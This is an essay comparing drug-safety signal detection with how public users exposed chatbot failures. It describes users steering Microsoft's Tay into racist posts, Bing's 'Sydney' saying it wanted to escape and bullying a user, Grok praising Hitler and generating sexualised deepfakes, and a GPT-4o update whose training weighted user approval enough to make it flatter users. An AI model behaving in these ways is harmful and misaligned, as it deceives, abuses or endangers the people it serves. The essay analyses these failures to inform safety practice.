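Doctors also leave most reactions unreported. They forget, lack time or don't know how the system works. If they neglected every reaction equally, the ratios would survive and signals would only take longer to appear. But doctors mostly report what they already suspect. Hashiguchi and colleagues followed six reactions in the FDA's database, three that were on the drug's label at launch and three that were not. The known reactions took two to ten months from launch to produce a statistical signal,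 and the unknown ones took 18 to 44 months. For the known reactions, the median time from the start of the illness to the FDA's receipt of the report was between 99 and 126 days, depending on the drug. For the unknown ones it was between 173 and 328 days until the FDA issued a public warning, and much shorter afterwards:

| Drug and reaction | FDA's first warning | Quarter in which the pair first met the ratio rule | Median days from illness to report, before and after the warning |
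|---|---|---|---|
| Telithromycin (an antibiotic), liver injury | January 2006 | January–March 2006 | 327.5, then 16 |
| Varenicline (for giving up smoking), suicidal behaviour | November 2007 | October–December 2007 | 173, then 57 |
| Exenatide (for diabetes), pancreatitis | October 2007 | October–December 2008 | 238, then 87 |

Some of the drop after the warnings may be an artefact, because the slowest reports of recent illnesses had not arrived when the data ended. Even so, publicity clearly changes what people report, which makes a rise in reports after a warning hard to interpret.

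The proportional reporting ratio did not meet the rule before the quarter in which the FDA warned doctors in any of the three cases, and for exenatide it met the rule a year after the warning. A related statistic did flag telithromycin one quarter before the warning. Presumably FDA staff became worried by reading individual cases, and the statistics crossed their thresholds later, perhaps partly because publicity prompted more reports.

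Hashiguchi and colleagues also recalculated the dates as if each late report had arrived 15 days after the illness began. The ratio would then have given a signal 10 to 14 months sooner for telithromycin and varenicline, and about three years sooner for exenatide. The 15-day legal deadline can't achieve this, because it starts only when the company hears of the case. The study covered six arbitrarily chosen reactions that had attracted a lot of media attention, and excluded slow harms such as cancer, so delays for other harms may well be longer.

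### Measured delays, and what each one measures

Researchers have used several methods to measure how long reports take to appear and how long regulators take to respond. The largest analysis covers 4,520 safety signals first communicated between 1986 and 2020 and takes its report dates from VigiBase. *Does patient reporting lead to earlier detection of drug safety signals?* (2018) uses 2,822 reports from the same database. *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, a library's summary of a 2017 study by Downing, Shah and colleagues, covers all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. The table also includes drugs withdrawn because of deaths, from a study by Onakpoya and colleagues, and the EMA's figure for its own committee.

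| Group | Start of the interval | End of the interval | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,520 signals | First report in VigiBase | First communication of the signal | Median 9–10 years |
| The same signals | Reports become statistically disproportionate | First communication | Median 6 years |
| Those with well-documented reports | First report | First communication | Median 2–3 years |
| *Does patient reporting lead to earlier detection* | First report | Detection of the signal | Median 10.4 years |
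| Onakpoya and colleagues, 81 drugs launched after 1950 | First reported death | First withdrawal in any country | Over 2 years for 47 percent |
| Downing and colleagues, 222 drugs | FDA approval | First safety withdrawal, new boxed warning or safety communication | Median 4.2 years, among affected drugs |
| EMA | Confirmed signal | Committee's recommendation | Median 5 months |

All of these intervals start after the first patient falls ill, so they leave out part of the attribution delay. But the nine or ten years from first report to communication overstate the time wasted. A widely used drug will collect a report of almost any illness by coincidence, so the first report may come from a patient the drug never harmed. The interval from the third report to communication is still seven years.

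The six years after the reports became disproportionate are harder to excuse. But researchers calculated the start of that period in hindsight, and only for drug-event pairs that somebody eventually judged to be signals. At the time, each pair was one of thousands that looked suspicious.

Good documentation goes with a much shorter delay. Researchers scored each report on whether it gave the patient's age and sex, the dose, the time to onset, the outcome and several other details. Where the average score was above 0.8 out of 1, the median delay was two years for the most serious types of event and three for the rest. Complete reports are easier to judge, so they probably save time, but better forms alone would probably not cut the delay from nine years to two. A doctor who is already convinced that a drug caused an injury is likely to write a fuller report, and an obvious reaction would have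 come to light quickly anyway.

The EMA has tried to detect the most serious harms sooner by listing 62 events, such as liver failure, that drugs often cause and that analysts should examine regardless of the statistics. Signals for these events were based on a median of 15 reports, compared with 20 for other signals, but they did not emerge any sooner after the first report.

The median delay also grew, from four or five years for signals communicated up to 2005 to nine or ten years for later ones. Some of this growth was unavoidable because VigiBase began in 1968, so a signal from 1990 could have at most 22 years of reports behind it. More of the recent signals also concerned old drugs.

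Patients contributed just over half the reports in *Does patient reporting lead to earlier detection of drug safety signals?*, but their reports came later, at a median of 8.3 years after the first report, compared with 7.0 years for professionals. This may be partly because many countries were slow to accept reports from patients.

Onakpoya and colleagues found that deaths came to light sooner after launch for newer drugs, but that the interval from the first reported death to withdrawal had not improved in 60 years. Their data end in 2013, so a drug launched in 2005 is included only if it was withdrawn within eight years. This should make recent delays look shorter than they are, yet they found no clear improvement. However, the study leaves out drugs that regulators investigated after a death and rightly kept on the market.

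The 4.2 years for American approvals includes the months or years in which few people were taking the drug. Of the 222 drugs, 71 had at least one safety event during a median follow-up of almost 12 years. Three of the 123 events were withdrawals, and the rest were safety communications or boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on an American label. Events were about twice as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early evidence of benefit. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports a median of 2.2 years to the first action for cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020, but it also counts ordinary label warnings, which are much more common.

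Most of the delay comes before anyone has confirmed that there is a signal to assess. EMA's five months cover only the last stage, and its committee has made a recommendation in as little as five days. If the committee worked twice as fast, its recommendation would come about ten weeks sooner.

### Six cases among 6.8 million doses

Reports can also reveal harm quickly. The FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine on 27 February 2021. On 13 April, 45 days later, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a pause. In *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*, Schuchat and Marks (2021) wrote that Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses and that the agencies were reviewing six cases of a rare clot in the veins that drain the brain. All six patients were women aged 18 to 48, and their symptoms had begun 6 to 13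 days after vaccination. One had died and another was in critical condition.

Six cases were enough partly because the illness was so unusual. The women had clots despite low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. A shortage of platelets normally causes bleeding. Fornell (2021) pointed out in *CDC and FDA Call for Pause on Janssen COVID-19 Vaccine* that doctors had already seen similar cases after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses a similar modified virus. The agencies also knew how many doses people had received, which regulators seldom know for an ordinary drug.

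Although the pause came too late for people who had been vaccinated in the previous two weeks and had yet to fall ill, the announcement could still help them. It told doctors that heparin, the blood thinner they usually use to treat clots, can make this condition worse.

The pause lasted ten days. By 23 April the agencies knew of 15 cases, all in women, 13 of them under 50. The risk was about seven per million for vaccinated women aged 18 to 49 and below one per million for older women. The risk to younger women was therefore about eight times the overall rate at the time of the pause, which was six cases in 6.8 million doses. No normal trial would have found this risk because, by the rule of three, it would have needed to vaccinate about 430,000 younger women to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case.

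The agencies let vaccination resume for all adults, with a warning about clots. The Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, a University of Washington group, summarised the results of the model their advisers relied on. In that model, six months of vaccination at half the earlier pace would prevent 586 to 1,435 deaths from COVID-19 and cause about 26 clotting cases. For women aged 18 to 49, the balance was much closer, with six deaths prevented and seven clotting cases caused per million doses.

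### Semaglutide and a rare injury to the optic nerve

Semaglutide, which Novo Nordisk sells as Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for weight loss, may cause non-arteritic anterior ischaemic optic neuropathy (NAION), a harm that is nearly as rare but much harder to attribute to the drug. Reduced blood flow damages the optic nerve, and the person suddenly and painlessly loses sight in one eye, sometimes permanently. NAION affects between 2.3 and 10.2 in 100,000 people over 50 each year. Diabetes, obesity, high blood pressure and sleep apnoea all seem to make it more likely, and people who take semaglutide often have several of these conditions.

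The warning came from an eye hospital. In July 2024, about six and a half years after Ozempic's approval, researchers at Mass Eye and Ear in Boston reported much higher rates of NAION among patients prescribed semaglutide than among those on other diabetes or weight-loss drugs. They had searched the records of more than 17,000 patients, and one of them called the findings "significant but tentative", according to *GLP-1 Drugs Ozempic, Wegovy Linked to Rare Blinding Condition*. Later estimates were much lower. Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026) gives the American figures, and EMA's *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect* (2025) gives the European one. GLP-1 drugs are the class to which semaglutide belongs, and the last three rows cover the whole class:

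| Evidence | Comparison | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Boston hospital, 2024 | Other drugs, in people with diabetes | 4.28 (1.62–11.29) |
| Boston hospital, 2024 | Other drugs, in people with overweight or obesity | 7.64 (2.21–26.36) |
| EMA's review of several large studies, 2025 | People with diabetes not taking semaglutide | About 2 |
| FDA's study of health records, 2026 | DPP-4 inhibitors, another type of diabetes drug | 1.43 (1.02–2.01) |
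| FDA's study of health records, 2026 | SGLT-2 inhibitors, another type of diabetes drug | 1.19 (0.91–1.54) |
| FDA's analysis of 126 trials, 2026 | Placebo or other treatment | About 1.7, from 15 cases |

The drop is unsurprising. The Boston patients had all seen specialists in optic nerve diseases, so they were an unusual group, and the researchers had so few cases that the intervals were wide. Small studies also tend to attract attention when their estimates happen to be too high.

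The trials don't settle whether GLP-1 drugs cause NAION, even with 134,253 patients. Ten people on the drugs had probable NAION, compared with five in the other groups. If the drugs had no effect, a split at least that uneven against them would occur about one time in four. FDA reviewers also found no mechanism in the animal data. A small risk still seems more likely than none, because the better studies of health records consistently point toward a higher risk with the drugs. EMA estimates about one extra case for every 10,000 people who take semaglutide for a year.

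Spontaneous reports contributed little to this, because a few dozen cases of an illness that these patients sometimes get anyway could not have established the cause. The Danish Medicines Agency received its first reports in the summer of 2024, around the time the Boston study came out, and had 28 by the end of May 2025, according to its *PRAC assesses that NAION could be a very rare side effect* (2025). It asked EMA for a separate review after two large studies of Danish health registers raised the same concern. Australia's regulator had received 36 reports for the three main GLP-1 drugs when it added its own warning, according to AusDoc's *GLP-1 RAs get boxed warning*.

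Regulators considering much the same question acted at different times. EMA's committee reached its conclusion in June 2025, 11 months after the Boston study, and the European product information changed on 30 September. Britain followed in February 2026 (MHRA, *Semaglutide (Wegovy, Ozempic and Rybelsus)*, 2026) and Australia in July (Attwooll, *TGA issues GLP-1 RA class-wide safety update*, 2026). In May 2026, two American societies of eye specialists still called the link only a "possible association" (epocrates, *GLP-1s and sudden vision loss*, 2026). The FDA required a warning on all GLP-1 drugs on 9 November 2026, 28 months after the Boston study, and its *MedWatch Alert* (2026) still describes the increased risk as "potential".

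The EMA's estimate implies about 140 extra cases for every million people taking semaglutide during the 17 months between the European conclusion and the American warning. An earlier American warning would have prevented few of these, since most patients would reasonably have stayed on the drug. The warning is mainly useful for getting people to a doctor quickly when their sight changes, and for making them consider stopping the drug before the other eye is affected. Warnings can also be wrong. In January 2026 the FDA asked companies to remove warnings about suicidal thoughts from three GLP-1 weight-loss drugs, after a review found no increased risk.

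### Searching health records directly

The Danish register studies and the FDA's study of health records are examples of *active surveillance*. Researchers use insurance claims, hospital records or national registers to find everyone who started a drug, then count how many later had a particular diagnosis, without waiting for a doctor to suspect the drug. They compare these people with similar patients who started a different drug. These studies include the number of users, which spontaneous reports lack, and cases that no doctor linked to the drug. They can also detect a modest rise in a common illness, which reporting ratios usually miss.

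The FDA does this through Sentinel, a network in which insurers and health systems keep their own records and run the agency's analyses on them. For the NAION study, Sentinel researchers followed adults with type 2 diabetes who started one of three types of drug between 2019 and 2024. The EMA has had a similar network, DARWIN EU, since 2022.

Even these networks need a lot of data to detect a rare harm. Patients on DPP-4 inhibitors had 26 cases of NAION per 100,000 person-years (one person-year is one person taking the drug for a year). At that rate, detecting a 43 percent increase at two standard deviations takes roughly 200,000 person-years in each group. A million users would accumulate that in under three months, but 10,000 users would take 20 years.

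A study's result depends on the comparison drug as well as the amount of data. Sentinel's result for GLP-1 drugs was statistically significant against DPP-4 inhibitors but not against SGLT-2 inhibitors, although both comparisons used the same GLP-1 patients. Doctors choose among these drugs partly by a patient's weight and heart and kidney health, so the groups can differ in health, and researchers can adjust only for recorded differences. Researchers also have to decide which illness to look for. Sentinel had records of GLP-1 users from 2019 on, but the FDA began evaluating NAION only after the Boston study.

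On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which is replacing seven databases. The agency now publishes reports as they arrive instead of every three months. This mostly helps outside researchers, because FDA staff could already see the reports. Even for them, three months is a small part of delays that run to years. The launch did not change what companies must report, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The FDA also intends the system to standardise reporting and improve data quality, according to its *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*. If doctors and companies then send more complete reports, that could save more time than faster publication.

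## Tay, Galactica and other chatbots whose failures users found within days

Users found serious faults in Microsoft's Tay and Bing chatbots, Meta's Galactica and xAI's Grok within hours or days of a release or update. The companies shut down or restricted all four within ten days. Many drug harms take years to emerge from adverse-event reports, partly because the patients might have fallen ill anyway. When a chatbot praises Hitler, the source is clear because anyone can read the reply under the chatbot's name.

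### Tay's 16 hours

Microsoft built Tay to study casual conversation and gave it the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24. Neff and Nagy explain in *Talking to Bots* (2016) that Tay used the technology behind XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot that had 20 million registered users in China and had held more than 10 billion conversations. Both programs searched stored conversations for suitable replies. Tay was also meant to learn from the people who wrote to it.

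*Tay AI*, a history on the internet culture website Know Your Meme, puts Tay's first post at 8:14 a.m. on 23 March 2016. At about 2 p.m. somebody mentioned Tay on a politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, and the thread drew 315 replies. Users steered Tay towards Hitler, race and conspiracy theories, then posted screenshots of the worst results. Some of the offensive posts only repeated users' words, but Tay also began to raise the same themes with people who had not mentioned them. Microsoft deleted posts through the day. *Microsoft Silences Its Tay AI Chatbot After Racist Rants* (Hernandez, 2016) reports that Tay signed off just after midnight with a message that humans needed sleep.

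By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 times, or 93,000 by Neff and Nagy's count. That is about 100 posts a minute, so staff would have had to read one or two every second to approve them all in advance.

Microsoft blamed Tay's failure on a "coordinated effort by some users", which explains much of the worst material. But users could also expose the fault without coordinating. In MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016), a reporter describes teasing Tay about pop music and getting a reply about rape.

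*Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reports that Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised on 25 March. Lee wrote that the team had filtered Tay's replies and tested the chatbot with varied groups of users, but he admitted a "critical oversight" over possible abuse, as quoted by Know Your Meme. These users had presumably wanted a pleasant chat. Tay gave prepared answers about Eric Garner, whom New York police had killed in 2014, so the team had expected some trouble. Yet when a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up.

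XiaoIce's history probably made Microsoft more confident than it should have been. By the rule of three, 10 billion conversations without a scandal would put the risk of a scandal below about 1 in 3 billion per conversation. That limit holds only if new users behave like the earlier ones. XiaoIce's record was very weak evidence about Americans who were trying to corrupt Tay. Drug developers face the same problem when they test a medicine in healthy volunteers and then give it to sick people.

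Microsoft's halt also failed once, on 30 March, when the company put Tay back online by mistake during testing. The account posted 4,200 messages in 15 minutes, most of them the same complaint about people talking too fast. The messages filled the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, according to *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously* (Meyer, 2016). Tay had about 50,000 followers when Microsoft first shut it down, so its audience had roughly quadrupled during a week of scandal.

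### Galactica's three days

Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, with a public demo on 15 November 2022. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues describe the model in *Galactica* (2022). They trained it on 106 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 83 percent of them from 48 million scientific papers. They hoped it could write literature reviews and encyclopedia articles, and find connections that no single reader would notice. It scored 68.2 percent on a test of recalling equations, compared with 49.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-3. Nearly a third of its answers were still wrong, and a wrong answer could appear in the same confident scientific prose as a right one.

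The Galactica team warned in its paper that a model which stores facts in its weights may blend them together, and called the result hallucination. Users soon got the demo to write fluent papers and articles full of false statements, some of them offensive. Meta took the demo down on 17 November, according to a VentureBeat (2023) retrospective.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the critics had spoiled a useful tool. "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" he wrote. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, later told VentureBeat that Galactica was a research project and that people had wrongly expected a product. She said that it hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training, and that Meta withdrew the demo to avoid misleading anyone into relying on it.

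Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, was more self-critical a year after the launch. In comments that Willison (2023) reproduced, Taylor wrote that an overstretched team of eight had released a demo of a base model "without checks". A base model has been trained to continue text, but not to answer carefully or to refuse. The team had relied on four disclaimers about hallucination. It had also wanted to see what scientists would ask, but journalists asked about things outside the model's field.

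LeCun had a point, because Galactica's answers to silly questions are poor evidence of how well it would answer a chemist's serious one. But Galactica was meant to help scientists with unfamiliar subjects, where they would struggle to spot a plausible error. The team's disclaimers had already described the fault that the public found, but the team misjudged how readers would react to it.

OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. It too stated falsehoods confidently, as OpenAI admitted in its announcement. Users noticed them at once, but OpenAI kept the chatbot online, and within two months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Finding a failure quickly therefore doesn't always lead a company to withdraw its product. People found ChatGPT useful enough to put up with its errors, and OpenAI had promised less than Meta had.

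Meta's halt was also incomplete, because it ended the demo but left the model's code available for anyone to download, as The Conversation pointed out at the time. For its next model, Llama, Meta made researchers apply for access, but somebody leaked a download link within about a week. Meta had no way to recall copies from other people's computers as a regulator can ask pharmacies to send back a drug.

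### Why hours were enough

One screenshot of Tay praising Hitler was enough to establish what had gone wrong, because official Microsoft accounts did not otherwise do this. By contrast, linking semaglutide to sight loss required a comparison group, since people also lose their sight without taking the drug.

Thousands of people were also looking for faults, many of them for fun. Tay's users posted their evidence as soon as they had it, where reporters and Microsoft's own staff could see it, and each success encouraged others to try. A doctor who suspects a drug reaction, by contrast, has to fill in a form and may never learn whether a colleague has seen the same one.

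Galactica's errors were harder to see, because a reader has to know some physics to notice that a fluent paragraph about it is wrong. Meta had offered the demo to the people best able to notice such errors. A general audience might have taken longer to notice them, except where the subject was absurd.

Users who search for a chatbot's failures can find out whether it can fail badly, but not how often it does. People post the shocking replies and leave out the dull ones, much as a database of adverse drug reactions leaves out the patients who stayed well. Nobody can work out from Tay's most notorious posts what share of its 96,000 posts were offensive.

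### A visible defect and a measured injury

Users found defects in Tay and Galactica within days, such as racist posts and invented facts, but neither case produced a count of people harmed by these defects.

Some of Tay's posts concerned real people. Zoë Quinn, a game developer whom online harassers had often targeted, objected that Tay was repeating abuse about Quinn. Such posts probably hurt, and other readers may have found the antisemitic ones frightening. To measure this harm, researchers would have needed to know who read which posts, how the posts affected them, and how they would have felt after an ordinary day on Twitter. Follower counts are a poor substitute because many followers saw only a few posts, while newspapers showed the worst ones to people who had never heard of Tay. Screenshots were also still circulating after Microsoft had deleted the originals (Fortune, 2016).

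Any harm from Galactica would have been more indirect. A false paragraph is harmless if the reader dismisses it, but a student who builds on it could waste months of work. Meta took the demo down after three days, which was very little time for that to happen, and nobody had yet looked for such cases.

It was reasonable to withdraw Tay and Galactica for their defects alone, just as a drug company that finds glass in a batch of vials recalls it without waiting for a patient to be injured. But the 16 hours for Tay and the three days for Galactica are the times from release to withdrawal, not the times it took to detect harm. Nobody measured whether anyone was injured or how long an injury took to appear. A company could therefore become much faster at finding offensive replies without getting any better at noticing users who are slowly becoming unwell.

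### Bing's chatbot and the length of a conversation

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine, using OpenAI's technology, to a limited group of users in 169 countries. Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, had a long conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, declared its love and wrote that it wanted to escape from the search engine. GeekWire reported that Roose found this so unsettling that he could not sleep afterwards, which is a mild injury to one person.

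The evening before Roose's column appeared, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* had already warned that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or adopt a tone the company had not intended. It said the likely causes were that the model could mix up which question it was answering in a very long session, and that it tended to copy the user's tone. A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far, so the longer a strange exchange goes on, the more strange text the next reply builds on.

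The length of a conversation resembles a cumulative dose. Bing's chatbot seemed mostly sensible for a few questions but usually became erratic after 15, much as fialuridine seemed safe in a 28-day trial but caused liver failure after about three months. On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, each a question and a reply, and users to 50 turns a day. The five-turn limit was a third of the length at which the trouble usually began. Within weeks Microsoft raised it to six turns and planned further increases, as doctors raise a dose once patients have tolerated a smaller one.

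The comparison is limited because the dose built up in the conversation, not in the user. Starting a new topic cleared it at once, whereas the fialuridine in a patient's DNA stayed there after treatment stopped. A limit on each conversation may do little to prevent any effects that develop over months of use, such as emotional dependence on the chatbot.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That is hard to accept for this fault, because testers could have held long conversations on purpose. Some users had talked to the chatbot for two hours, which is a very short test by the standards of drug safety. Random sampling of ordinary conversations would have taken more work. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* reported that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages, so a tester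 would have needed a sample of about 300 to be 95 percent sure of including one. Microsoft's better excuse was that it had not fully foreseen people using a search engine for company and entertainment, and so may not have thought to test for it.

#### The complaint from India

Microsoft had received a warning on 23 November 2022, 76 days before the launch, when a user in India complained on the company's support forum that a chatbot called Sidney was misbehaving. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, quotes replies in which the chatbot insulted the user and insisted that nobody would listen to a complaint. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, recognised the same arguing and bullying that users encountered in February.

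Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, and Microsoft did not comment on them, but they are unlikely to be forged. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was the code name of a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020, and the thread dates from before the public knew the name or the style, so a hoaxer would have had to guess both. Microsoft also said it had used earlier models in those tests, so the complaint doesn't prove that the February version already behaved this way in November.

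According to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, the user also swore and made threats as frustration grew. This makes the case more like the later ones, because Microsoft itself attributed the trouble to long sessions and to the chatbot copying users' tone.

The small test therefore worked, because a user found the fault and reported it, but Microsoft handled the report badly. Ben Schmidt, the data specialist who found the thread in February, said the Microsoft representative who answered it had "no idea what's going on". A hospital makes the same mistake if it files a doctor's report of a strange reaction without showing it to anyone who knows the drug. The five-turn limit came 86 days after the complaint but only ten days after the launch.

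### Grok in 2025 and 2026

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users publicly on X, formerly Twitter. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed the software that passes posts to Grok, and the change brought back old instructions. Over the next day Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, sometimes unprompted, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said the update was live for 16 hours (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025).

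The 16 hours that began at 11 p.m. ended at 3 p.m. the next day. xAI said its staff noticed the replies "on the morning of July 8". If that means between 6 a.m. and noon, they took seven to 13 hours to notice and another three to nine to switch Grok off. Much of the time before they noticed was night in California, but people elsewhere were awake and reading the replies. iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reports that xAI thanked X users for feedback that helped identify the problem. Staff could have stopped Grok within minutes of seeing the replies, so a faster decision might have prevented between a fifth and a half of the exposure.

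To find the cause, xAI removed parts of the instructions and watched what changed. It blamed lines that told Grok not to worry about offending people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Bing's chatbot had copied its users' tone two years earlier without being told to. xAI's explanation came three days after the halt. As with the TGN1412 trial, the halt did not have to wait for an explanation. The repair was easy because the fault was in written instructions and not, according to xAI, in the underlying model.

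An episode in February 2025 had been even quicker. xAI let people read Grok's standing instructions, and several users noticed a new line telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, told users the company reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. Because users could read the instructions, they found the defect before anyone had to show that Grok's answers had become biased. Publishing a chatbot's instructions takes little effort and exposes mistakes of this kind early, though it doesn't reveal faults in the chatbot's training.

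#### A fault that some users wanted

Around New Year 2026, users were getting Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. According to *grok*, a series of posts by Masnick and Bode on the news site Techdirt, this was happening in public, and Musk at first joined in by asking for a picture of himself in a bikini. As more reporters pointed out that the targets included children, Musk warned that people who used Grok this way would face consequences.

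Users and reporters found this fault about as quickly as they had found Grok's antisemitism, but fixing it took far longer. In June 2026 an investigation found that Grok's platform was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, months after xAI had pledged to act, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). This doesn't prove that Grok was still making new ones, but those already online continued to harm the women they depicted.

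In July 2026 xAI sued one of its users over such material and described Grok as a "neutral tool". Its complaint mentioned at least 244 arrests of users over child sexual abuse material, according to *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes* (Novak, 2026). Few such figures exist, and this one counts suspects rather than victims. One user can make images of many people, and many victims may never learn that the images exist.

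The antisemitic posts embarrassed xAI and pleased few of its customers, so the company had every reason to stop them. Some customers wanted the images, however, and most of the people harmed by them were not customers. This difference in incentives probably delayed the response to the images more than any technical difficulty did, though filtering images is also harder than deleting a few lines of instructions.

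### Is public release the quickest test?

Microsoft defended Bing's early release on the ground that testing "can't be done solely in the lab". In May 2023 Microsoft (2023) again called real-world testing and feedback critical to the product's success. The dates give this some support:

| Fault | Start of the interval | End of the interval | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay's racist posts | Launch, 23 March 2016 | Taken offline | 16 hours |
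| Galactica's false science | Launch, 15 November 2022 | Demo withdrawn | 2 to 3 days |
| Bing's erratic long conversations | Launch, 7 February 2023 | Five-turn limit | 10 days |
| Similar behaviour in the Indian test | Complaint, 23 November 2022 | Five-turn limit | 86 days |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Update, 7 July 2025 | Replies disabled | 16 hours |
| Grok's sexualised images | Public by New Year 2026 | Some still online in June 2026 | Over 5 months |

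These failures became famous partly because users found them quickly, so they don't represent the chatbot faults that nobody has noticed yet. The dates also don't show much progress in nine years, since Tay and Grok each ran for about 16 hours.

A simple calculation shows how quickly users are likely to expose a fault after a public release. Suppose people hold *N* conversations a day with a chatbot, a share *f* of the conversations contain a recognisable fault, and a share *s* of the people who meet the fault complain in public. There will then be *N* × *f* × *s* complaints a day. With 100,000 conversations a day, a fault in one of every 1,000 and complaints from one person in ten, that makes ten complaints a day, and the first will probably come within hours. If the conversations are intimate and only one in 10,000 of the people who meet the fault would publish them, the first complaint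 takes about 100 days on average.

Provocation raises *f*. The users who ganged up on Tay made offensive replies far more common than they would have been in ordinary use, and so exposed in an afternoon a fault that might otherwise have taken weeks to find. A fault that users like lowers *s*, because few people complain about a reply they enjoyed. Such a fault can even look like success. In Bing's first week, 71 percent of the ratings users gave its answers were positive, and a chatbot that flattered people, like the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, could raise that figure. When a harm is gradual, *f* may be zero, because no single conversation contains anything to complain about. Having a thousand times as many users then doesn't reveal the harm any sooner, and it puts a thousand times as many people at risk.

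The public quickly finds faults that are visible and easy to provoke, and its size is difficult to match. But a company can hire people to provoke its chatbot before release, in long conversations as well as short ones. Although they will miss some faults that a crowd would find, they would very likely have found Tay's, and what they found would not have appeared in anyone's feed. Bing's case supports the claim even less, because a small test had produced a clear complaint 11 weeks before the launch. Microsoft could have learned of the problem sooner by having somebody who knew the product read its support forum.

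## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, that made the chatbot flatter its users, and withdrew the update within days. The halt was about as quick as those for Galactica and Bing, but this time a group of ordinary users had tried the new version before its release and liked it. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, and users complained at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Their *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

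By Sunday OpenAI had decided the update was a mistake. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back first, and paying users got it later on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The update was in use for at most five days, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a large share of them had probably talked to it.

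OpenAI gave that figure in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), detailing how it had trained and tested the update.

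### How training rewarded flattery

To make an update, OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of good replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI's system scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

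A change in those weights can reverse which reply scores higher. Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 10 percent of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.63. If approval makes up 40 percent, the flattering reply does, by 0.72 to 0.68. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI described a shift of this kind. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

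The ratings were probably the most important change. OpenAI staff who examined the update concluded that the company had given too much weight to conversations users liked, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Publicly, OpenAI called this only an early assessment. The update also included newer data and changes to how the model used ChatGPT's memory, which carries information from earlier conversations into later ones. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, much as two drugs can pass separate trials and still be dangerous together.

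The evidence about memory is weaker. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. The effect is plausible because a model that remembers a user's opinions has more of them to agree with. It would be easy to miss in a test that starts every conversation afresh.

### Good scores and uneasy testers

Before the release, OpenAI had put the update through several kinds of test:

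| Test | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Replies to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
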